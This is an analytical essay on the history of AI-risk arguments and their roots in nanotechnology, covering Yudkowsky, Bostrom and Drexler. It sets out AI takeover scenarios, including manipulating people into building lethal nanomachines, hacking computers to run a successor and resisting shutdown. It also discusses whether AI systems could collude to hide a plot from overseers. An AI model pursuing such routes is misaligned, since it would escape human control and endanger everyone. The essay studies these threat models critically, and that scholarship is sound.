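With invented values of 30 percent for $n$ and 20 percent for $a$, the risk is 44 percent if nanotechnology comes first and 20 percent if AI does. On these assumptions AI should always come first, but people who hurry may build it less carefully. In this example, racing makes sense only if the risk from hastily built AI is below 44 percent.

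In the late 1990s Yudkowsky in effect set $a$ at zero, because he believed a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. If AI posed no danger, hurrying to build it had no downside.

He later harshly criticized this reasoning, pointing out that he had already been planning to run "full steam ahead on AI" and that nanotechnology had only given him a different reason to do so. He learned from nanotechnology that humanity could die out, but this didn't change what he was doing.

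The attack-and-defence argument also has weak points. Nuclear weapons have beaten defence since 1945, as he said, but people have survived so far, partly because each side could retaliate. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised others. Lara Foster thought a smaller accident, such as a poisoned water supply, would probably come first and lead to strict regulation. Nick Tarleton expected fast self-copying factories to cause war on an enormous scale, and thought this much more likely than an outbreak of replicators.

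Another reader, who used the name billswift, recalled that in the late 1990s he had put the odds of a nanotechnological doomsday at roughly even. He thought a mistake with a weapon was much more likely than a gray goo accident. He also thought the danger grew as one group came closer to a monopoly, because several rival developers could deter one another. Drexler, by contrast, had wanted one force to have a comfortable lead. These recollections were written in 2008, but they suggest that people who had absorbed Drexler's warning did not necessarily accept his plan.

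### How AI itself became the danger

*Raised in Technophilia* belongs to a series of posts about Yudkowsky's mistakes. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the events to roughly 2000–2003 and the last realisation to 2003.

In "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "That Tiny Note of Discord", Yudkowsky described how he had once defended the belief that superintelligence would be good. He reasoned that if some things are truly right, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and act accordingly, and if nothing is right, it doesn't matter what the machine does. He concluded that nobody needed to give the machine any values.

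The argument fails because a mind can know what people call right and still have no motive to do it. An AI acts on the goals its design gives it, and intelligence does not guarantee that those goals include human welfare. Minsky had warned in 1984 that a powerful machine might put its own goals ahead of ours, but Yudkowsky seems to have reached the point by arguing with himself.

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, at first as a backup in case his theory was wrong. In "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth" he described clinging to his old plan while adding more and more safeguards to it. By his account in "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he fully accepted only later that his original project could have killed everyone if it had worked.

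The Riemann example in *Creating Friendly AI* is evidence that by 2001 Yudkowsky saw the danger but still expected sensible designers to avoid it fairly easily.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays require some caution as evidence of what he thought a decade earlier. He wrote them to teach readers how to reason, and a story with clear errors and clear corrections suits that purpose. On his website, he also tells visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person". For a historian, though, the messages he disowned are more valuable than the essays, because he wrote them before he knew how his views would change.

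### The Singularity Institute and its donors

When Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, they wanted to be the first to build a superhuman AI. According to Watkins, they came together after Yudkowsky published "Coding a Transhuman AI", set up the institute in Atlanta, and planned to start from Yudkowsky's own programming language. The institute later became known for its warnings about AI.

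The Foresight Institute's first blog post, in May 2000, announced a version of this paper and is the one dated link to Foresight from this period. It shows that someone at Foresight knew of Yudkowsky's work in the year he founded his institute and thought it worth announcing. The post is not evidence that Foresight provided him with collaborators or money.

The Singularity Institute reportedly recruited people and found donors at Foresight events. This is plausible, since the events brought together wealthy technologists who already took such ideas seriously, but it is harder to confirm for the best-known donor, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Watkins writes that Thiel provided early funding but doesn't say how he came to know Yudkowsky. The Foresight Institute's history of its first thirty years mentions several donors and many gatherings, but neither Thiel nor the Singularity Institute.

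Thiel was involved by September 2007. The interviewer for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* first met him that month at a party for about a hundred guests at Thiel's San Francisco house, held for the opening of the second Singularity Summit. The magazine described Thiel as an adviser to the institute. Even if he met Yudkowsky through Foresight, that would help explain how the institute grew, but not why anyone founded it.

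### Bostrom's list of 2002

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also took part in the extropians' discussions, covered both dangers in one academic paper, "Existential Risks". He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He listed the ways this might happen, with the sudden disasters in rough order of probability.

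He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone might switch off. Accidental gray goo came sixth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a measurement, but it suggests that he worried more about a malicious person with replicators than about AI.

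Bostrom cited Drexler, so in his case the debt is documented. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a destructive replicator would be easier to build than an active shield against it. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was one that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's Riemann example from the year before and the remarks that others attributed to Minsky.

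A year later, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom gave the argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. Superintelligence might remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. Yudkowsky had used this reasoning when he thought AI was safe, but Bostrom listed AI among the dangers, so he added that people should develop it with great care. Such care is difficult to combine with speed, because the more seriously people take the danger from nanotechnology, the less time they will think they have to be careful.

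### Whether they needed Drexler

Vinge had written about the singularity in *Omni* before Drexler's *Engines of Creation* came out, so he did not take the idea from that book. In 1993 he quoted I. J. Good at length on the runaway growth of machine intelligence, and complained that Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He took his estimate of when computers would match the brain from Moravec. *Engines of Creation* is one of thirty entries in his list of sources, which also includes Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Vinge cited Minsky's book only in a passing remark that a strongly superhuman mind might have many competent parts.

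Science fiction had also explored many of these ideas. Vinge listed a novel of the 1960s by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer*, and his own stories going back to 1966. He thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel the effect of the coming change, because they tried to write specific stories about future technology and couldn't see past the change. In Greg Bear's "Blood Music", from June 1983, engineered cells become intelligent, run out of control and transform the world in a very short time. A reader could therefore have learned to fear tiny self-copying things from science fiction rather than from Drexler.

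Drexler's proposal, molecular nanotechnology, first made Yudkowsky think about extinction. When asked about other threats in 2008, Yudkowsky said he had noticed engineered plagues only after nanotechnology, and that neither nuclear weapons nor robotic weapons had struck him as likely to kill everyone. Drexler's idea reached him through Regis's book and other people's arguments, and there is no sign that Minsky played any part in this.

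Yudkowsky's later fear of AI came from giving up the belief that intelligence leads to goodness, which was unrelated to molecular machines. In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good.

### The critical histories

Some critics tell this history as the growth of an ideology. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials make up the name. They argued that these overlapping movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argued that developers should build systems with defined tasks, because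 nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

The science journalist Adam Becker criticized the same visions on physical and economic grounds in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that the futures technology billionaires promise, including superintelligent machines and space colonies, rest on weak science and give powerful people an excuse to neglect present problems.

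James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist institute, had answered an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument in 2023. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumped together philosophies with incompatible beliefs and ignored the left-wing side of transhumanism. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the overlap in people is real. Vinge, Hanson and Yudkowsky all posted to the extropians' list in the same week of September 1998. But sharing a mailing list is poor evidence that they shared a creed. People on the list disagreed about whether anyone could understand posthumans, and Yudkowsky remembered them disagreeing about whether nanotechnology would be safe. Yudkowsky himself went from wanting to build superintelligence quickly to fearing it.

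Gebru and Torres's engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. They could be wrong about eugenics and still be right that general systems are impossible to test. On that point they are closer to people who fear AI than either side usually admits.

Watkins offers a more personal explanation. He thinks Yudkowsky was always really writing "about and against death", not about AI, and he draws on the critic Frank Kermode's idea that people imagine an apocalypse to give history the shape of a story. As evidence, he cites Yudkowsky's words about his brother, who died in 2004 aged 19. But Yudkowsky dated his change of mind about AI to 2000–2003, so this loss cannot have caused it. Watkins also gets the order of events wrong, putting the website Less Wrong, which opened in 2009, before the paper that led to the Singularity Institute.

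Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge years earlier. When Horgan called the singularity an escapist fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". What matters, he said, is what happens when an AI improves itself. Suppose that an improvement of size $\delta$ lets it find another of size $k\delta$, and so on. If $k$ stays below 1, the total is limited:

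$$\delta+k\delta+k^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-k}$$

If each improvement is half the size of the one before ($k=0.5$), all the improvements together come to only twice the first. If $k$ stays above 1 for long enough, each improvement is bigger than the last and Good's intelligence explosion follows. People's fear of death has no effect on $k$, which depends on facts about computers and algorithms.

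That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks a motive refutes a prediction. But nobody could measure $k$ in the 1990s, and people who gave money or years of work to the cause were relying largely on the judgement of the people making the predictions, so it was reasonable to ask what the predictors wanted to be true. Yudkowsky had asked this about himself when he first noticed the danger of nanotechnology, in 1997 or 1998. He recalled in 2008 that he had decided he must have missed the danger because he was too attached to the benefits he expected.

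## What later AI-risk arguments kept from nanotechnology

In his 2018 London talk, Drexler said that for years people could discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, whereas now "you can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology." Arguments about AI risk still included nanotechnology, but its role changed. Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, and Bostrom, in his 2002 list, treated it as a danger in its own right, while Yudkowsky's later writing treats it mainly as something a dangerous AI might use.

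### From a separate danger to an AI's tool

Bostrom (2009) still named molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as separate risks of the coming century, citing Drexler for the first and Yudkowsky for the second. He thought nanotechnology might produce weapons that "dwarf both thermonuclear bombs and biowarfare agents". People could build and use such weapons without any help from AI.

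Yudkowsky (2006) had already connected the two dangers in a draft chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. An AI that thought much faster than people would still have to wait for human factories and laboratories, unless it had a faster way to make things. Yudkowsky suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI might need only a short time to develop molecular nanotechnology, or something else that did the same job.

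This affected what he expected laws to achieve. He thought legislation might lead most developers to build safe AIs, even if some made mistakes. If AIs stayed roughly equal in power, the safe majority could restrain the rest. But the majority couldn't do this if the first AI to pull ahead could quickly outbuild everyone else. Nanotechnology mattered to his argument because it could let an AI use its greater intelligence to gain physical power.

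Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but he no longer assumed that the AI would be safe. He added that huge nanocomputers would make AI easier to build but not safer.

### The list of 2022

By 2022 Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, he listed his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, to kill everyone. He usually used nanotechnology as his example of how it might do so. In his scenario, an AI with internet access gets people to make its first molecular machines without their knowing whom they are working for. Those machines build tougher ones, which he called "diamondoid bacteria", that multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

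The two stages in Yudkowsky's story are the ones Drexler proposed in 1981, when he suggested using protein machines to build a second generation of tougher machines. Yudkowsky called the story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better that he couldn't think of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the way proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2. That is a fair reply to doubts about the first stage of his scenario, in which an AI designs proteins, but AlphaFold 2 is much weaker evidence that the second stage could use those proteins to build tougher machines.

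Nanotechnology also appears in the list as part of a possible rescue. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first had a safe and powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was using nanomachines to find and "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and had chosen it to show roughly how much power the task would take. Drexler's leading force had a similar job in 1986, but it was to be a group of democracies rather than a single AI project.

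He also used nanotechnology as a measure of difficulty. Developers train AI systems by letting them fail many times, but nobody could afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. An AI that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned on safer tasks to a very different one, and its good behaviour would have to carry over as well. The argument would work equally well with any other difficult and dangerous task.

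### The book of 2025 and its supplement

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They moved the case for nanotechnology to an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Like Drexler, they started from living cells. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. They argued that if nature can make such things, a superintelligence could make better ones.

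Their explanation of why nature has not already done so is fuller than Drexler's was in 1981. Evolution can easily spread a mutation that helps on its own, but has great trouble with a design that needs several changes at once. Suppose an improvement requires five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population. If they are inherited independently, the chance that one organism has all five is:

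$$0.1^5=0.00001=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

An advantage that requires five genetic changes together has almost no chance of spreading if only one organism in 100,000 has all five and breeding separates them again. An engineer can make all five changes at once. Evolution also works mostly with proteins, which suit it because they often keep working after small changes. But proteins are poor material for a strong machine, because their folded shapes depend on forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

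As an example of what might be possible, Yudkowsky and Soares described Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire-like pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across that stores oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that this exact design might well fail, but they answered, as Drexler had answered his own critics, that engineers need only one design that works.

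They then wrote that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". They deliberately wrote a takeover story in which the AI has no general ability to build things with atomic precision. Tiny molecular machines appear only at the end, when the AI pushes its technology towards the limits of physics. Another part of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, calls the technologies in that ending speculative. They still expected a superintelligence to have an overwhelming technological advantage, so nanotechnology remained part of their forecast after they stopped using it as a premise.

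### What the argument needs

Whether they are right to treat nanotechnology as optional depends on how likely the other routes are. Suppose an AI is hostile and much more capable than people. Let $p$ be the chance that it can develop nanotechnology quickly, in which case it wins, and $q$ the chance that it wins by other means if it can't. Its total chance of winning is:

$$p+(1-p)q$$

If $p$ is 50 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, someone who puts $q$ at 90 percent gets a total of 95 percent, which falls only to 90 percent if nanotechnology turns out to be impossible. Someone who puts $q$ at 10 percent gets a total of 55 percent, which falls to 10 percent. Proof that nanotechnology is impossible would therefore hardly change Yudkowsky's estimate, but it would reassure anyone who found the other routes far-fetched.

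Several of those routes appear in *AGI Ruin*. An AI might break into enough computers to run a more intelligent successor, or manipulate people into doing what it wants. In his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like", the AI researcher Paul Christiano described people gradually losing control, without any new weapon, as they handed more and more decisions to AI systems.

These routes do not all give an AI the same advantages. An AI that relies on people, power stations and chip factories can't kill everyone without endangering itself until it has replacements for them. Without nanotechnology, it would probably need longer to get them, and it would leave more signs for others to notice. Slow or impossible nanotechnology therefore weakens the claim that everyone could die suddenly and without warning much more than the claim that people could lose control of AI.

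Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed out that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the inventions of the next century. This is a good reason not to infer safety from a list of methods that all look impractical, but it doesn't justify assigning a high probability to methods nobody can name. Any estimate of $q$ has to rest on other grounds.

### The technical objections

The best-known critique of the 2022 scenario is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 forum post on whether such machines were a deadly threat or a dead end. Its author consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about experiments in mechanosynthesis. Experiments were the right evidence to examine because an AI would need the chemistry to work in practice, while Smalley and Drexler had argued about whether it could work in principle. Experimenters had got no further than moving or replacing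 single atoms.

Drexler had not written much about the second stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, the transition from machines that work in water to a dry factory. In January 2015 he spoke to a charitable funder that was investigating nanotechnology. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part as a scientific adviser. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler described a gradual path from soft machines to hard ones. Soft machines, built from biological molecules in water, are difficult to design but fairly easy to make. Hard machines, which work in a dry environment, are easier to design, but nobody can make them yet. To get from one to the other, he suggested reducing the use of liquid a little at a time.

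Unlike a desktop factory, the diamondoid bacteria also have to collect light, take their materials from the air and keep working outdoors. Calculations supporting the feasibility of a factory with prepared chemicals and a steady power supply do not cover all this. Yudkowsky's machines are closer to the free-living replicators of *Engines of Creation*.

A further objection is about time. Yudkowsky and Soares called such engineering mostly "a cognitive challenge", and expected the testing to be fairly quick. They also estimated that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. Suppose human engineers would need 30 years to develop a technology, 25 of them for thinking and 5 for waiting on experiments. If only the thinking speeds up, the AI needs:

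$$\frac{25\ \text{years}}{10{,}000}+5\ \text{years}\approx 22\ \text{hours}+5\ \text{years}$$

To finish in weeks, a superintelligence would have to avoid most of the experiments, run them in parallel or learn much more from each. It could surely do some of this, but nobody knows how much. Published work may not contain the information it needs about how the parts behave, in which case thinking could not replace the experiments. Drexler's fast molecular arms would help only after someone had built the first one.

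Drexler has become more hopeful about the path to nanotechnology and less interested in its bearing on AI. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he wrote that deep learning had removed the obstacle of protein design after forty years of disappointing progress, but that a long chain of developments remained, with several more generations of materials and devices. He told readers they could set the subject aside for now, because robotics and automated research would have broadly similar effects. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he wrote. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about a great deal, but neither now rests his main argument about AI on nanotechnology.

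### From the agora to AI services

Drexler's own approach to AI grew out of a different part of his early work. He and Mark S. Miller had designed an agora, or market of trading programs. The programs would be spread across a network of computers and serve owners with different goals. Authors would earn royalties whenever someone used their programs, and users would shape the system by choosing what to buy.

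Some thirty years later, Drexler returned to this way of thinking in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019). He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a single rational agent pursuing its goals, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed to look instead at how developers produce AI systems through research and what tasks those systems perform.

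In Drexler's account, each system does a bounded task, a particular job with limited time and resources. One of those jobs is developing new services. AI could therefore help improve AI faster and faster, as in Good's intelligence explosion, without any one system trying to make itself more powerful. People could eventually get a service for almost any task. Drexler thought this range of services would give them what they hoped to get from AGI.

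Drexler's favourite example was a translation program. A better translator needs to know more about history, chemistry and human motives, so a superb one might know almost everything. But it would still only turn text in one language into text in another, so Drexler saw no reason to call it an agent.

He also separated learning from competence. We call children intelligent because they can learn, and experts intelligent because they can already solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn could still solve those problems. Similarly, developers can train a system, stop its learning, and use what it has learned for one job.

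The report and the agora both replace one powerful mind with many limited systems. The report's proposal, the later of the two, is more cautious about how those systems are motivated, because an AI service does its job and stops, whereas a program in the agora has to earn an income to survive.

### Whether people will want agents anyway

Someone at the 2018 talk asked whether an agent that could learn anything and do anything would be more useful than more limited systems. Drexler replied that "agents are great", and that the question was what kind people wanted and for what purpose. A self-driving car, for instance, is an agent with a limited job. He doubted that training one system to do everything was a coherent idea, and asked what reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control tennis-playing robots.

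Language models have since provided part of the answer. Training a model to predict text taught it a good deal of chemistry and Greek at once. This counts against Drexler's doubt about general training but supports his view that a system can have very broad knowledge without long-term goals of its own. Developers then turned these models into agents because customers wanted systems that would finish a long job without constant help.

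Drexler tested his idea on the hard case of war. He argued that military leaders would not want to give up their power to a machine that guessed what they wanted. Instead, they would ask for several plans, with different effects on the enemy, on civilians and on foreign opinion, and choose among them. He thought there would be time for this because strategy unfolds fairly slowly. But in 1986 he had warned that in a race between powers with advanced AI, falling a day behind could be fatal. If that warning was right, a commander who stops to compare plans may lose to one who lets the machine decide.

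Drexler turned to motives in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). Every intelligence we know evolved, and animals that did not try to survive left no descendants, so we expect any intelligent thing to want to survive. Developers produce AI differently, so it need not have this drive. This is a useful correction to Vinge's story of the prisoner.

The argument from goals, which Yudkowsky took for granted in *AGI Ruin*, does not depend on a machine wanting to survive. A machine with no such wish may still resist being switched off if that would prevent it from finishing its task. Minsky's chess machine did not need a survival drive to be dangerous either. Drexler's remedy is to limit the task so that seizing more resources would not help. That works as long as the people giving the orders accept the limits, and someone who wants to make as much money as possible may not. Drexler agreed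 that releasing a money-maximising system onto the internet without checks could lead to "nasty scenarios".

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent essays, lists several questions he says little about. They include what people would do when they do want agents, how the future he envisions might go badly wrong, and what to make of models so large that only a few companies can afford to build them.

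### Whether AIs can check one another

In a reply to Drexler on the Alignment Forum, Soares argued that dividing AI into services would only move the problem of making it safe. He thought that either the separate systems would be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem.

Drexler answered that Soares had mixed up two of his arguments. Drexler claimed that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to conspire against people under conditions that developers could easily arrange. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about one another's programs and act together, even if people had set them up as rivals.

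Much depends on how different the systems are. Suppose twenty AIs could join a plot, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is:

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

If a plot needs twenty AI systems to stay silent, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the plot will fail about seven times out of eight. But if the twenty are copies of one model in the same situation, they will probably all decide alike, and the chance that they all stay silent may be close to 90 percent. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem with honest mistakes in programs written by students. Drexler can reasonably reply that developers could use different models, give them different information and reward them for exposing one another. This would make collusion harder, but it would not guarantee that every system big enough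 to matter was independent.

Services can also be dangerous in combination, even if they don't conspire with each other. Someone who wants to cause harm might use one program to plan, a second to break into computers and a third to pay people for help, with each doing only a limited job. Checking whether each program follows its instructions would not reveal the problem, because every program would be following them.

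### Who would hold the power

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI ends up with the power, so it hardly matters whether its makers are kind or greedy if they cannot control it. Drexler still worries about human rulers, as he did throughout *Engines of Creation*. He told his London audience that he was scared by AI's power to amplify the purposes of bad actors, and that the greatest threat over the next ten or twenty years was instability. He mentioned political propaganda, attacks on computer networks and an arms race that ended in nuclear war.

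He considered an AI takeover possible but unlikely. He pointed out that taking over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, probably on the first attempt, despite its surveillance and AI of unknown ability. He thought an intelligent system would reject this as a bad plan.

The disagreement about nanotechnology matters again here because Drexler assumed that rivals would have roughly comparable technology. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that an AI with a lead of only a few months in nanotechnology could destroy every competitor, human or machine, before they caught up. China's defences would be of little use if such a lead is possible; otherwise, an ambitious AI would face many of the obstacles that have stopped human conquerors.

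Drexler's strategy has changed more than his worries. In 1986 he wanted the democracies to stay ahead. In his recent work he wants to persuade the great powers that racing is not worth the risk for any of them, because AI could make nearly everyone much better off. At the London talk he imagined a future in which billionaires competed to build starships while the poorest families in Africa could afford to go into orbit. The billionaires would still be at the top, so they would have less reason to resist such a future.

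This deals with greed better than with fear. Two governments can both become richer, but only one can be ahead, and each may race because it expects the other to. Drexler hoped security systems could one day be both harmless and effective enough to remove that fear. His active shields had a similar purpose, and he still had no working design.

### The forecasting record

Critics ask why anyone should trust Drexler about AI after his forecasts about nanotechnology. In 1995, he and six other futurists made predictions for the next thirty years. He expected that by 2026 there would be working assemblers, uploaded minds and people revived after being frozen. A later comparison ranked him last of the seven. He had also told the Senate that major applications by about 2007 would not be surprising.

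Some of Drexler's other forecasts were more accurate. In 1986 he expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and the World Wide Web arrived in time, though without all the functions he wanted. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, and there were none, although he had also said that a well-organised project might build them in that time.

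His defenders answer that he is better at seeing what is possible than when it will happen, and that he now makes few predictions about dates. *Futurism's Track Record* gives this some support, reporting an impression, formed by looking up many old predictions, that futurists were often right about what technology could do but too optimistic about how soon. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Feynman as an example. In 1959 he calculated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of material 0.13 millimetres wide. By their figures, a modern memory card holds a fifty-seventh as much information in a block 0.6 millimetres wide. It stores information about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's speck would, but is still a huge advance on anything he could have bought.

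The defence helps Drexler less than it seems. A claim that something is possible can never fail if it has no date, and his main claim about assemblers remains unproven. The same author also thought that futurists, like everyone else, had little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences of technology. Drexler's recent writing is largely about those consequences, including how governments will behave and whether people will keep control of their machines. The warning also applies to Yudkowsky, whose forecasts go well beyond engineering.

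Readers can judge Drexler's arguments without trusting his forecasts. They do not need to believe in assemblers to see that a translation program can contain a great deal of knowledge without being an agent. But his confidence that rival powers will recognise their common interest depends on his judgement about people and timing, which his record gives little reason to trust.
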